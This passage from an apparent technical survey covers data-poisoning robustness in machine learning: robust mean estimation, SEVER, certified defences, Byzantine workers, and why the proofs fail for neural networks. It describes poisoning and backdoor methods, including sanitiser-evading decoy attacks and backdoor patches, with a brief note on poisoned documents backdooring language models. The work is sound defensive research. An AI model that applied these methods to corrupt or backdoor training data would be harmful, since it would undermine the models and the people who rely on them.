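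An adversary who shifts the mean of the data must also increase the variance in the direction of the shift. To move the mean by a distance s, a share ε of the points must lie on average s/ε away in that direction, which adds about s²/ε to the variance there. If clean data have variance 1 in every direction and the learner finds no direction with variance above 2, then s²/ε is at most about 1. The shift is therefore at most about √ε, or 0.1 when ε = 0.01, regardless of the number of dimensions.

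The filter algorithm turns this observation into a procedure. A practical version comes from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017).

1. Compute the mean of the points and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Draw a cutoff at random between 0 and the highest score, remove every point that scores at or above it, and return to step 1.

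The random cutoff makes each point's chance of removal proportional to its score. In the example, the mean lies at 1 along the suspicious direction, so each copy scores 99² = 9,801 and the clean points score 2 on average. The first round removes all 10,000 copies and, on average, about 200 of the 990,000 clean points. Even if an adversary places its points more cleverly, the corrupted points account for most of the total score whenever the variance is well above the threshold, so each such round removes more corrupted points than clean ones on average.

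If the clean data are assumed only to have bounded variance, the best achievable error is of order √ε. Stronger assumptions allow smaller errors. For data made of independent binary features, none nearly constant, Diakonikolas and colleagues obtained an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which is about 0.02 for ε = 0.01 if constants are ignored. For Gaussian data with unknown mean and covariance, they obtained a distance of order at most ε·log^(3/2)(1/ε) between the estimated and true distributions.

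Lai, Rao and Vempala's method removes gross outliers, then divides the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. In the low-variance half, corruption can't have moved the mean far, so the ordinary average is accurate enough. The method repeats the split on the high-variance half until one dimension is left, where robust estimation is easy. With 1,024 dimensions this takes ten splits. Each split leaves an error of order √ε in its own set of directions, and these errors combine to about √(ε·log p) for p dimensions. The error bound therefore grows slowly with dimension, unlike the filter's.

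### Robust gradients at every step

For any fixed weights, the gradient of the expected loss is the average of the gradients on individual examples. An adversary who corrupts a share of the examples corrupts the same share of these gradients. Estimating the true gradient is therefore a robust mean estimation problem, even if the model is nonlinear.

In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), Prasad, Suggala and colleagues run gradient descent but replace the average gradient at each step with a robust estimate. For corrupted data they use Lai, Rao and Vempala's estimator. They assume each example comes independently from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary fixed distribution otherwise, which makes their adversary somewhat weaker than one that inspects the sample and then replaces examples.

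The estimates are never perfect, so the proof has to show that gradient descent tolerates their errors. Suppose that each estimate is off by at most αD + β, where D is the current distance from the best weights, and that the curvature of the expected loss lies between μ and L in every direction, with μ above zero. With a step size of 2/(μ + L) and α below μ, the distance after t steps is at most

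κᵗ × (starting distance) + β/(1 − κ), where κ = (L − μ + 2α)/(L + μ).

For μ = 1, L = 3, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, κ is 0.6. Training that starts at a distance of 10 ends within 0.31 after ten steps. More steps lower the bound towards 0.25 but not below it, because the corruption keeps biasing the gradient.

For linear regression with unlimited data, the final error is of order σ√(ε·log p), where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart prove a sharper bound for Gaussian inputs, but Prasad and colleagues assume only bounded moments (up to the eighth for the inputs and the fourth for the noise). The tolerable ε is proportional to (μ/L)²/log p, so the method tolerates less corruption when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

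Robustly estimating the gradient gives an error that doesn't grow with the size of the true weights, unlike estimating the average of x·y directly. Large weights make the products x·y large, so corrupted products are harder to detect. Near the true weights, the gradient of a clean example comes only from the noise in its label, so corrupted gradients are easier to detect. In simulations with 10% corrupted examples, the error of Prasad and colleagues' method stayed roughly level as the number of weights grew, while TORRENT's rose. The researchers also reconstructed photographs of faces partly covered by ten square blocks, treating each pixel as a training example for a linear model. Their method's average error was 0.09, compared with 0.175 for TORRENT and 0.05 for the best reconstruction the model could produce from an uncovered photograph.

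### SEVER

Running a robust estimator at every step takes a lot of computation. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm that wraps around an ordinary learner, such as least squares or SGD, and runs the estimator only after training has finished.

1. Train the learner on the current set of examples.
2. At the resulting weights, compute each example's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
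3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most, and score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
4. Apply the filter. If it removes any examples, go back to step 1; otherwise return the weights.

After training, the average gradient on the training data is close to zero, but poisoned gradients may be cancelling clean ones. If the poisoned gradients are large and aligned enough to do this, the filter detects them and the learner retrains. Once the filter finds nothing to remove, the average gradient on clean data must also be small.

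In SEVER's theorem, an adversary may inspect the sample and replace any share ε of it. The theorem assumes that, at all weights in the permitted region, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and their sample average is within σ√ε of the true average. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns weights at which the gradient of the expected clean loss is at most γ + O(σ√ε), where γ measures how close the base learner gets to a stationary point. At the edge of the region, the bound applies only to directions that stay inside it. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound.

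For a convex loss, a small gradient implies a small excess risk. A convex function lies above its tangent, so the loss can't fall by more than the size of the gradient times the distance to the best weights. If the permitted region has radius r, this gives

excess risk = O((σ√ε + γ)·r).

If the curvature is also at least ξ in every direction, the bound improves to O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ). For ε = 0.01, σ = 1, ξ = 1, r = 10 and a learner with γ = 0, the bound falls from about 1 to about 0.01, ignoring constants.

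For a non-convex loss, SEVER guarantees only an approximate stationary point, which does little to bound a neural network's error. Diakonikolas and colleagues say the method can handle neural networks, and the theorem does apply to them if its assumptions hold. But those assumptions include a variance bound that must hold for all permitted weights, and the experiments use only linear models.

Robust gradients can give a stronger guarantee for a non-convex loss if the learner can find its global minimum. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) connects gradients to excess loss. Suppose the gradients of the clean and corrupted average losses differ by at most ρ at all weights, and the minima of the two losses are a distance D apart. Moving from one minimum to the other changes the two losses by amounts that differ by at most ρD, so the minimum of the corrupted loss has an excess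 clean loss of at most ρD. This argument doesn't use convexity, but it requires the gradients to be this close at all weights, and SEVER's filter checks them only where training stopped. Also, no efficient method is known for finding the global minimum of a general network's loss.

Even for convex models, the guarantees are much weaker than the measured performance. For the hinge loss, which a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) minimizes, the theorem gives an error of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.32 at 1% corruption (ε = 0.01). The theorem for least squares requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, or 10¹⁴ for d = 100 features at the same corruption level.

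Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on far smaller datasets, including one from a drug-discovery database with 3,084 training examples and 410 features. The attack added points whose products x·y exactly cancelled those of the clean points, much as the single label of −12 did in the earlier example, so that regression would learn weights near zero. With 10% added outliers, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they mainly discarded good examples, which gave the outliers more influence. The version of SEVER in these experiments removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples for a fixed number of rounds, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

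### A bound on the worst attack against one dataset

SEVER's theorem depends on a variance bound that is hard to verify for a particular dataset. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) instead computes a number for a given dataset and defence. The attacker sees the n clean examples and adds εn poisoned ones. The defender discards every example outside some feasible set, then trains a linear classifier with a convex loss on the rest.

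The bound holds because the defender picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data. Take any fixed weights, and suppose their average loss on the clean data is 0.05 and their loss on the worst feasible example is 1. If ε = 0.03, their total loss divided by n is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.08, whichever feasible examples the attacker adds. The defender's total loss is no higher, so it is also at most 0.08 when divided by n. Losses are never negative, so the defender's average loss on the clean data alone can't exceed 0.08 either.

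Any fixed weights give a valid bound, and the algorithm searches for those that give the lowest. It alternates between finding the feasible example that the current weights fit worst and adjusting the weights to fit it better. The examples it finds form a candidate attack. When the feasible set is fixed in advance and the loss is convex, the training loss under this attack approaches the bound as the number of poisoned examples grows, so the bound is close to the true worst case.

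The certificate is approximate because it makes two assumptions:

- The loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data.
- Discarding the clean examples that fall outside the feasible set barely changes the model.

It also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for assessing a defence at the design stage.

They tested two sanitisers together. The sphere defence discards examples too far from the centre of their class, and the slab defence discards those too far from it along the line joining the two class centres. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, Dogfish has 1,800 images of dogs and fish, and IMDB has 25,000 reviews with 89,527 distinct words. The table gives the highest test error any tested attack achieved.

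| Dataset | Error on clean data | Defender knows the true class centres | Defender estimates the centres from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | about 1% | at most 4% with 30% poison (certified bound 7%) | 40% with 30% poison |
| Dogfish | about 1% | at most 4% with 30% poison (certified bound 10%) | 22% with 30% poison |
| IMDB | 12% | 23% with 3% poison | not reported |

The certificate was small for the image datasets because their classes are well separated and the sanitisers leave little room for harmful examples. IMDB has tens of thousands of word features, most of them irrelevant, so an attacker has many more ways to add harmful examples that stay inside the feasible set.

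A real defender doesn't know the true class centres. If the defender estimates them from the poisoned data, a large attack can shift the estimates, which tilts the slab and lets through examples that the original slab would have excluded. With at most 5% poison, the two image datasets remained certifiably safe, but with 30% the sanitisers failed.

The argument assumes that the defender finds the weights with the lowest total loss, but training a neural network may not find them because the loss is non-convex. Steinhardt and colleagues note that an attacker could steer training into a bad local minimum. Their method can still generate attacks on such a model, but the upper bound no longer holds.

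### Attacks that pass the sanitisers

The text data proved more vulnerable than the 2017 attacks had suggested. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five sanitisers, each discarding 5% of each class. Two were the sphere and slab defences with estimated centres. The other three discarded, respectively, examples with a high training loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples far outside the low-dimensional space that holds most of the data. With 3% poison, the strongest attacks raised the test error from 12% to 29% on IMDB and from 3% to 24% on Enron, a spam-classification dataset with 4,137 training emails.

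The attacks work partly by clustering the poisoned examples, because a sanitiser that removes isolated points won't discard an example with several copies nearby. Clustering also barely limits what the attacker can achieve. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a support vector machine with a fixed convex feasible set for each class, any weights the attacker can induce with many different poisoned examples can also be induced with only two distinct ones, one per class, repeated as necessary. The attacker can add a little random noise to the copies so that the defender can't simply delete duplicates.

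The fastest of the three attacks first chooses "decoy" weights that fit the clean training data fairly well but do badly on the test set. It then searches for feasible poisoned examples whose gradients at the decoy weights cancel the clean gradients, so that training settles near the decoy. The poisoned examples can have a low loss at those weights, like the bad example with input 20 that trimming failed to remove. On Enron, this attack reached 17% test error in 27 seconds, compared with 286 minutes for an attack that follows the gradient of the test loss.

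These results don't contradict the 2017 certificate. At 3% poison, the gradient-following attack barely affected MNIST-1-7 and raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%, which Koh and colleagues describe as consistent with the earlier bounds. The attacks don't challenge either of the certificate's assumptions. To construct them, Koh and colleagues assume that the defender discards no clean examples, and one of the three attacks substitutes clean training loss for test loss. They mention that an attacker might do more harm by tricking the sanitiser into discarding especially useful clean examples. The certificate's second assumption rules out such an attack, and the 2018 experiments didn't test one. The models were still linear, with convex losses.

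SEVER resists these attacks better because their poisoned gradients line up. To cancel the average clean gradient at the decoy weights with 3% poison, the average poisoned gradient must point the opposite way and be about 33 times as long. The average clean gradient may be short compared with the gradients of individual examples, so the poisoned gradients needn't be unusually long. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated attacks on Enron with Koh and colleagues' method. At 1% poison, SEVER's worst error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the alternatives.

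With 3% of the data poisoned, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.53%. Six of the 48 attacks caused high error by including some poisoned examples that the model at first classified correctly. These examples had zero hinge loss and therefore zero gradient, so the filter couldn't detect them until it had removed the other poisoned examples. A third round of filtering reduced the error on all six attacks to at most 7.4%.

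### Corrupted data and corrupted gradients

In distributed learning, many machines or phones, called workers, keep their own data and send gradients to a central server, which averages them and updates the model. Some workers may be malicious. A poisoned worker follows the training procedure on data that an adversary corrupted beforehand, whereas a Byzantine worker, a term from distributed computing, can send any vector and change it in response to what the other workers send.

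A server can protect itself by replacing the average of the workers' gradients with a robust rule similar to the filter. One such rule, SMEA, averages the group of n − f gradients whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, where n is the number of workers and f the number that may be malicious. Earlier work had found that robust training achieves similar guarantees on the honest workers' training loss under data poisoning and Byzantine attacks, though test performance in experiments was worse under Byzantine attacks.

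Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, explain the difference through uniform stability, the largest expected change in the loss on any test point when one honest training example changes. Uniform stability limits the average gap between training and test loss. For convex losses, poisoned workers worsen the stability of training with SMEA by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). Byzantine workers worsen it by at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) when they make up at least a third of all workers. With f = 40 malicious workers out of n = 100, the two expressions are 0.67 and 1.41. With f = 49, they are 0.96 and 4.9.

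The proof of the lower bound constructs an attack, illustrated here with 100 workers, 40 of them Byzantine, and a model with one weight. Of the honest workers, 30 send the gradient 1 and 30 send −1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. The Byzantine workers all send about 2.06. SMEA selects the 60 gradients with the smallest variance, which are the 40 Byzantine ones and 20 of the honest 1s, with a variance of only 0.25. Their average is about 1.71, so the weight moves steadily in the wrong direction. If one honest example is changed so that one worker's gradient is slightly below 1, the Byzantine workers detect the change and switch to an enormous value. SMEA then discards their gradients and the average returns to almost 0, so changing that one example alters every later step of training.

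Poisoned workers can't carry out this attack because they must fix their data before training starts, so they can't react to another worker's gradient. Their gradients also come from the actual loss, which in this example limits them to values between −1 and 1, so they can't send 2.06. A guarantee against Byzantine workers therefore covers data poisoning too, but it can overstate the harm poisoning can do. When fewer than a third of the workers are malicious, Boudou and colleagues have only an upper bound of order √(f/(n − f)) for the Byzantine case, so the gap is still unproved there.

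## Why the proofs did not carry over to finite networks

The guarantees for linear and convex models don't extend to networks of fixed width because their proofs fail at several steps. Some of these failures expose weaknesses that an attacker could use, while others only mean that the proof needs a different argument.

### Small differences can grow at every step

When the loss is convex, training can tolerate a poisoned step because later steps don't magnify the damage. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) worked out when this is true. It compares two SGD runs that start from the same weights and process examples in the same order, on datasets that differ in a single example. The runs stay identical until they reach that example. If no gradient is longer than G and the step size is η, each run then moves by at most ηG, so they are at most 2ηG apart after that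 step.

After that, both runs take their steps on the same examples but from different weights, w and v. The smoothness constant L limits how different their gradients can be: at most L times the distance between w and v. One step changes the gap from w − v to

(w − v) − η × (gradient at w − gradient at v).

If the old gap has length D, the second term has length at most ηLD. In the worst case the two terms point the same way, so

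new gap ≤ (1 + ηL) × old gap.

With ηL = 0.1, a hundred steps can multiply the gap by 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

For a convex loss the two terms partly cancel. With a single weight, the gradient never falls as the weight rises. The run with the larger weight therefore has the larger gradient, which moves it back towards the other run. Each shared step multiplies the gap by a number between 1 − ηL and 1, so the gap can't grow as long as η is at most 2/L. Hardt and colleagues prove the same for any number of weights. If the loss also curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, the gap shrinks at every shared step.

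These factors make an enormous difference over a training run. Suppose an adversary alters 600 of 60,000 examples, and SGD takes 60,000 steps with η = 0.1, G = 1 and L = 1. For a convex loss, the expected distance between the clean and poisoned runs is at most 120. With γ = 1 it is at most 0.02, however long training lasts. Without convexity, the same calculation gives a bound with more than 2,400 digits. This is much worse than the trivial bound: each run moves at most 0.1 per step, so the two can't end up more than 12,000 apart.

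Hardt and colleagues handle the non-convex case by making the step size at step t proportional to 1/t. If ηL is 0.1/t instead of 0.1, a hundred steps multiply the gap by at most about 1.7. But the weights can then move only about a twentieth as far, which limits how much the network can learn. The proof also relies on a "burn-in period". SGD usually takes many steps before it reaches the one altered example, and by then the steps are small. If 1% of the data is poisoned, SGD reaches the first poisoned example after about a hundred steps on average, so most of that protection disappears.

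A better analysis can't remove the exponential growth in general. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed a smooth non-convex loss and two datasets differing in one example for which, at a constant step size, the instability after T steps is at least e^(aT/2)/n² for some constant a. Their loss isn't a network's, however. The instability grows because the loss curves downwards in one direction. On −w²/2, for example, each gradient step with η = 0.1 multiplies w by 1.1. A network's squared error can't keep curving downwards like this forever, because it can't fall below zero.

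Experiments on real networks suggest that the sensitivity exists but doesn't follow the exponential formula. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Both copies saw the same examples in the same order, but the researchers slightly changed the weights of one copy at a chosen moment. In some trials the change imitated an extra training step on a random batch, which is close to what a poisoned example does. To compare the finished networks, they measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. (In the earlier example with labels |x|, the perfect solutions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a barrier between them at (0, 0).)

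Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training, and halfway through, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights had any effect. The distance between the copies grew, but not exponentially. A wider and shallower network was more stable, though it still diverged when the change came at the start. The early change affected which solution training found, but both copies in a pair reached similar accuracy. This is a problem for a proof that tracks the weights, but it doesn't show that poisoning early in training makes predictions much worse.

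*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that tiny changes early in training lead to substantial barriers. During this phase, there are also considerable changes in the network's empirical kernel, which measures how similar the gradients of different examples are. A network therefore has no fixed counterpart to TORRENT's Λ and λ.

For ReLU networks, L may not even exist. The slope of max(0, z) jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so two nearly identical sets of weights can have very different gradients. Such jumps can push two training runs apart even when the loss is convex. For example, if two runs on the loss |w| are at 0.001 and −0.001, their gradients are 1 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, one step moves them to −0.099 and 0.099, which makes the gap between them 99 times as large. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*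 (2020) shows that the stability bound for nonsmooth convex losses becomes vacuous at the step size normally used for a single pass over the data.

### Many weight settings fit the same data

Proofs for linear regression show that training approaches the true weights w*, but a network has no single w*. Swapping two hidden units, along with their output weights, leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so a layer of ten different units has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. ReLU units add a continuous symmetry, because multiplying a unit's input weights by any positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number also leaves the predictions unchanged. If training adjusts both layers, every good setting of the weights therefore lies on a curve of equally good ones.

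Prasad and colleagues' argument for robust gradient descent fails when equally good weights form a curve. Their bound on the distance to the best weights shrinks only if the loss has positive curvature in every direction. The curvature is zero along the curve, so the bound never shrinks.

These symmetries are only a problem for the proof. Equivalent weights make the same predictions, so a theorem can use the distance to the nearest equivalent weights, or compare only the predictions. The symmetries also don't seem to explain the divergence that Kwok and colleagues observed. When they reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as they could, the barriers didn't get lower. A better matching method might still lower the barriers, though Kwok and colleagues think that unlikely.

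Different weights can also fit the training data equally well while making different predictions elsewhere, and this matters more for security. For example, if all the clean inputs are positive and y = x, the two-unit network max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) fits them perfectly with weights (1, 0) or (1, −3). But at x = −1, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 3. An adversary who adds one example with x = −1 and y = 3 can make the learner choose the second network over the first without raising the loss on any clean example. Linear regression has the same weakness when the inputs don't vary in every direction. TORRENT's theorem rules out this case by requiring λ to be large enough.

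### Training can stop at bad weights

SEVER's excess-risk bounds require a convex loss, because a stationary point of a non-convex loss can have a risk far above the minimum. A single poisoned label can lead training to such a point.

Suppose a ReLU unit, max(0, wx), has learned the correct weight w = 1 from positive inputs with y = x. The next example is poisoned, with x = 2 and y = −10. The prediction is 2, so the gradient of the squared error is 2 × 12 × 2 = 48, and a step with η = 0.1 moves w to −3.8. The unit now outputs zero on every positive input. Its gradient is also zero there, so clean examples with positive inputs no longer change w. Clean examples with negative inputs, whose correct label is 0, move w up towards 0 but never past it.

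A linear model would recover from the same attack. On clean examples with x = 2 and y = 2, each step cuts its error by four fifths, which takes w from −3.8 to 0.04, then 0.81, then 0.96. Gradient steps on a convex loss keep moving the weights back however far the poison has moved them, whereas part of a ReLU network's loss surface is flat, and there the gradient is zero and the weights stay where they are.

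Limiting the size of each step would prevent this particular attack, and in a wide network other units can take over from a dead one. In practice, ordinary training of large networks usually reaches a low training loss. Hardt and colleagues noted this success, but also that theorists knew little beyond convergence to stationary points. The obstacle is therefore a real danger for very small networks, while for large ones it is more that no one could prove what usually happens in practice.

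### Spare capacity lets a network fit the poison too

Many of the earlier defences assume that the model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. TORRENT discards the examples that the current model fits worst, which works if one linear function can't fit both the clean labels and the corrupted ones. A large enough network can fit both. If it does, every residual is zero, and TORRENT can't use residuals to tell corrupted examples from clean ones. SEVER's filter, which relies on gradients, also fails because an example with zero squared error has a zero gradient.

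The best-known demonstration of this capacity to memorize is *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones, and standard image networks still learned to reproduce nearly all of them. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks must have memorized which label went with each image.

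Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a theorem about when such capacity makes a backdoor possible. They study classification with two labels, where some rule h* available to the learner labels all clean data correctly and the learner picks any rule with the fewest training errors. The adversary chooses a patch, such as a special character in an email, that doesn't change an example's true label. It then adds patched examples of one class (spam, say) to the training set, labeled as the other class. The attack succeeds if, however much clean data the learner has, it can fit all the training data perfectly and then misclassifies at least a fraction 1 − ε of patched test examples.

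Their measure of vulnerability, memorization capacity, counts how many irrelevant patterns a class of rules can memorize while still giving the right answers on clean data. A class can memorize k separate sets of inputs if, for each of the 2^k ways to label them, it contains a rule that gives those labels and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability one.

- If the class can memorize at least one set of patched inputs, a backdoor attack exists. With probability at least 1 − δ it succeeds using a number of poisoned examples of the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε, where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.
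- If the class can memorize no such set, no attack of this kind can succeed.

For V = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first part gives about 1,000 poisoned examples, ignoring constants. The formula doesn't include the number of clean examples, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents. It doesn't predict their figure of 250, because it is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs and V is enormous for a language model.

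A small model can have spare capacity too. Suppose 100 of the 784 pixels are black in every clean image. A linear classifier can put any weights on those pixels without changing its predictions on clean images, so it can memorize at least 100 patterns. If the images vary along far fewer directions than there are pixels, and the classes are well separated, even a patch in a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like. But if the clean data fill the whole input space, a linear classifier through the origin has no spare capacity.

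Richer classes can have spare capacity even when the data leave no gaps. Manoj and Blum's example is a class of rules on the interval from 0 to 1 that may switch between the two labels up to d times. If the true rule switches once and the learner allows nine switches, the eight spare switches let the learner memorize at least four patterns. Each pattern uses one switch to change the label at a point and another to change it back, and clean data almost never land exactly on that point.

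Limiting a model's capacity can expose the attack. Manoj and Blum consider linear classifiers that must keep every training example at least a given distance from the decision boundary, and adversarial patches that move an input by no more than that distance. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no such classifier fits all the data, so the learner can detect the poisoning. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, removing enough of the poison and learning a rule that resists every allowed patch are nearly equivalent problems, so a method for one yields a method for the other. But the learner has to know which patches are possible, and the computation may be intractable.

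A network's spare capacity is an obstacle to ruling out backdoors. It is less of an obstacle to bounding excess risk, because a network that memorizes a wrong label at one input may still be right almost everywhere else. Proving that the damage stays local requires some control over how the network behaves between training points, which counting its training errors doesn't provide.

### Finding good weights can be computationally hard

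For a network, TORRENT's refitting step can be intractable even when all the labels are clean. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1992), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights for this network reproduce a given set of labels is NP-complete. An algorithm that efficiently found such weights whenever they exist would solve this problem, so none exists unless P = NP.

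Training a larger network than the one that produced the labels can't get round this in general either, as Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov (2009) showed in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*. They studied rules that accept an input only if it passes several linear tests, which a two-layer network can represent. If the number of tests grows as even a small power of the number of input features, no efficient algorithm can learn all such rules on all distributions, whatever kind of model it outputs, unless certain lattice-based cryptosystems are insecure.

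Corrupted labels make a single ReLU unit much harder to fit. With clean labels, every positive label gives an equation, w·x = y, and every zero label gives an inequality, w·x ≤ 0, so a linear program can find weights that satisfy them all.

With arbitrary labels, finding the best-fitting unit is at least as hard as vertex cover, the graph problem that Gupta and colleagues also used. Give the unit one weight for each point of the graph and one weight for a constant feature, and build the following training set:

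| Example | Nonzero features | Label | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | constant = 1 | 1 | many |
| One for each link between points u and v | u = 1, v = 1, constant = −1 | 0 | many |
| One for each point v | v = 2, constant = −1 | 1 | one |

The many copies of the constant example keep the constant weight at almost exactly 1. The link examples then force w_u + w_v to be at most about 1, so at most one end of any link can have a weight noticeably above 1/2. For a point v, the unit outputs max(0, 2w_v − 1), which is zero unless w_v is above 1/2. A zero output gives a squared error of 1. At least one end of every link therefore has an error of about 1, so the points with errors form a vertex cover. The lowest possible total error is almost exactly the size of the smallest cover. For a triangle it is 2, reached by giving one point a weight of 1 and the other two 0. Without the max(0,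 ·), the same data would be an ordinary least-squares problem.

This construction uses very artificial inputs, but some of the difficulty remains with well-behaved inputs. In *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (2019), Surbhi Goel, Sushrut Karmalkar and Adam Klivans study a single ReLU with Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels. They show that getting within a small ε of OPT, the lowest error that any ReLU achieves, is as hard as learning sparse parities with noise. In that problem, a noisy label depends on whether the sum of a few input bits is odd or even, and the task is to find those bits. Researchers widely believe it to be intractable. Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans also give an efficient algorithm with error on the order of OPT^(2/3), which is about 0.01 when OPT is 0.001, ignoring constants.

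These results rule out a general theorem that an efficient algorithm will find the best possible network for all inputs and labels. Any provable guarantee for an efficient algorithm therefore needs additional assumptions or has to be weaker. The results don't show that training fails on real data, which may be much easier than the worst case.

### A planted pattern can look like a natural one

Outlier removal assumes that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in a way the defender can describe in advance. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without structural information about the clean data, a defender can't tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

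A spam filter's training set might include 200 messages that contain an unusual symbol, all labelled "not spam". The symbol might be part of a legitimate company's signature, in which case the filter should learn it, or an attacker might have put it into 200 spam messages. If the text of the messages doesn't show which happened, the dataset can be exactly the same in both cases, so any defence must treat them the same way. Deleting the messages would protect the user if there was an attack but harm the user if the messages were legitimate. Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors rests on the same reasoning.

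The same obstacle also affects the filter for robust averages. If 1% of the clean data lay far away in one direction, the filter would delete those points as if they were poison. The linear theorems avoid this by assuming that clean data have bounded variance or a similar property. For images and text, it is much harder to write down an assumption that covers rare but legitimate features and excludes triggers.

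Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Under a formal version of this assumption, they develop a detection algorithm that has theoretical guarantees and also works in practice. The guarantees do not cover an attacker who plants a feature weaker than the strongest natural one.

### Ways around the obstacles

A theorem can avoid some of these difficulties by restricting the setting enough. One approach keeps the weights so close to their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model. This requires a very wide network, and results that replace the network with its linear approximation can be exact only in the limit of infinite width. Sosnin and colleagues note that an earlier certificate for label poisoning in graph neural networks is sound and complete for the approximation but may not be for a network of finite width.

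A bound computed for one training run avoids several obstacles because it needs neither a true set of weights nor a low final loss. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) observe that the usual stability formulas are vacuous even for small networks with several layers. They compute a region that must contain the trained weights after any replacement of up to k training examples. They can also use the region's growth with k to bound the expected gap between training and test loss for other datasets from the same distribution, but this does not bound accuracy under attack. The computed regions widen with depth and training time and can also become vacuous.

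| Route | Obstacles it eases | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near the starting weights | Growing differences; bad stopping points | The network must be very wide, and its features barely change |
| Restrict the architecture | Many equivalent weights; spare capacity | The theorem excludes most networks in use |
| Restrict the data distribution | Computational hardness; planted patterns that look natural | Users can rarely check the assumption |
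| Change the learner | Growing differences; bad stopping points | The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary SGD |
| Compute bounds for one run | Many equivalent weights; bad stopping points | Exact bounds are expensive, and cheaper ones may be too loose to certify anything |

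## Very wide networks that stay near their starting weights, 2019 to 2021

A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight barely changes. Theorists call this the kernel regime, and many arguments that fail for general networks work in this regime.

### Why training becomes linear

In this work, theorists usually divide the output of a two-layer network by √m so that it stays moderate as the width m grows. The output weights are +1 or −1 at random and stay fixed. Training changes only the hidden weights W, which start at random Gaussian values W₀. Near the start, a first-order expansion approximates the network's output f(x; W):

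f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + φ(x)·(W − W₀),

where φ(x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to the hidden weights, computed at W₀. These slopes depend on the input but not on W, so they act as fixed features. The right-hand side is linear in W, which makes any convex loss on the output convex in the weights too.

For ReLU units, the expansion is exact as long as no unit switches on or off. Suppose the input x has length 1 and training has to raise the output of a network with m units by 1. About half the units are on, and moving each of them by 2/√m is enough. That is 0.2 with 100 units and 0.002 with a million. Before training, w·x for each unit follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so about 16% of the units in the smaller network are close enough to zero to switch, compared with 0.16% in the larger one.

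The similarity φ(x)·φ(x′) between the features of two inputs is the neural tangent kernel. Let H be the table of these similarities for all pairs of training examples. If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient step on the linear approximation changes the predictions on the training set by

new predictions = old predictions + ηH × (labels − old predictions).

Because H stays fixed, a proof can set conditions on it before training starts, as TORRENT's proof does with Λ and λ. The loss is also convex, so small differences between two training runs don't grow exponentially.

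### Clean labels first, corrupted labels later

The formula for the predictions also shows why a network that could memorize corrupted labels may not do so at first. Suppose ten training images are nearly identical. Nine have the correct label 1, and an adversary has changed the tenth label to −1. Each image has similarity 1 with itself and 0.99 with the others, the predictions start at 0, and η is 0.1. After one step, the network predicts 0.793 for the nine images and 0.791 for the tenth, so all ten predictions have the right sign. Each step removes over 99% of the error in the average prediction but only 0.1% of the error in the differences between images. The prediction for the tenth image doesn't turn negative until step 588, so a network that stops training before then still classifies that image correctly.

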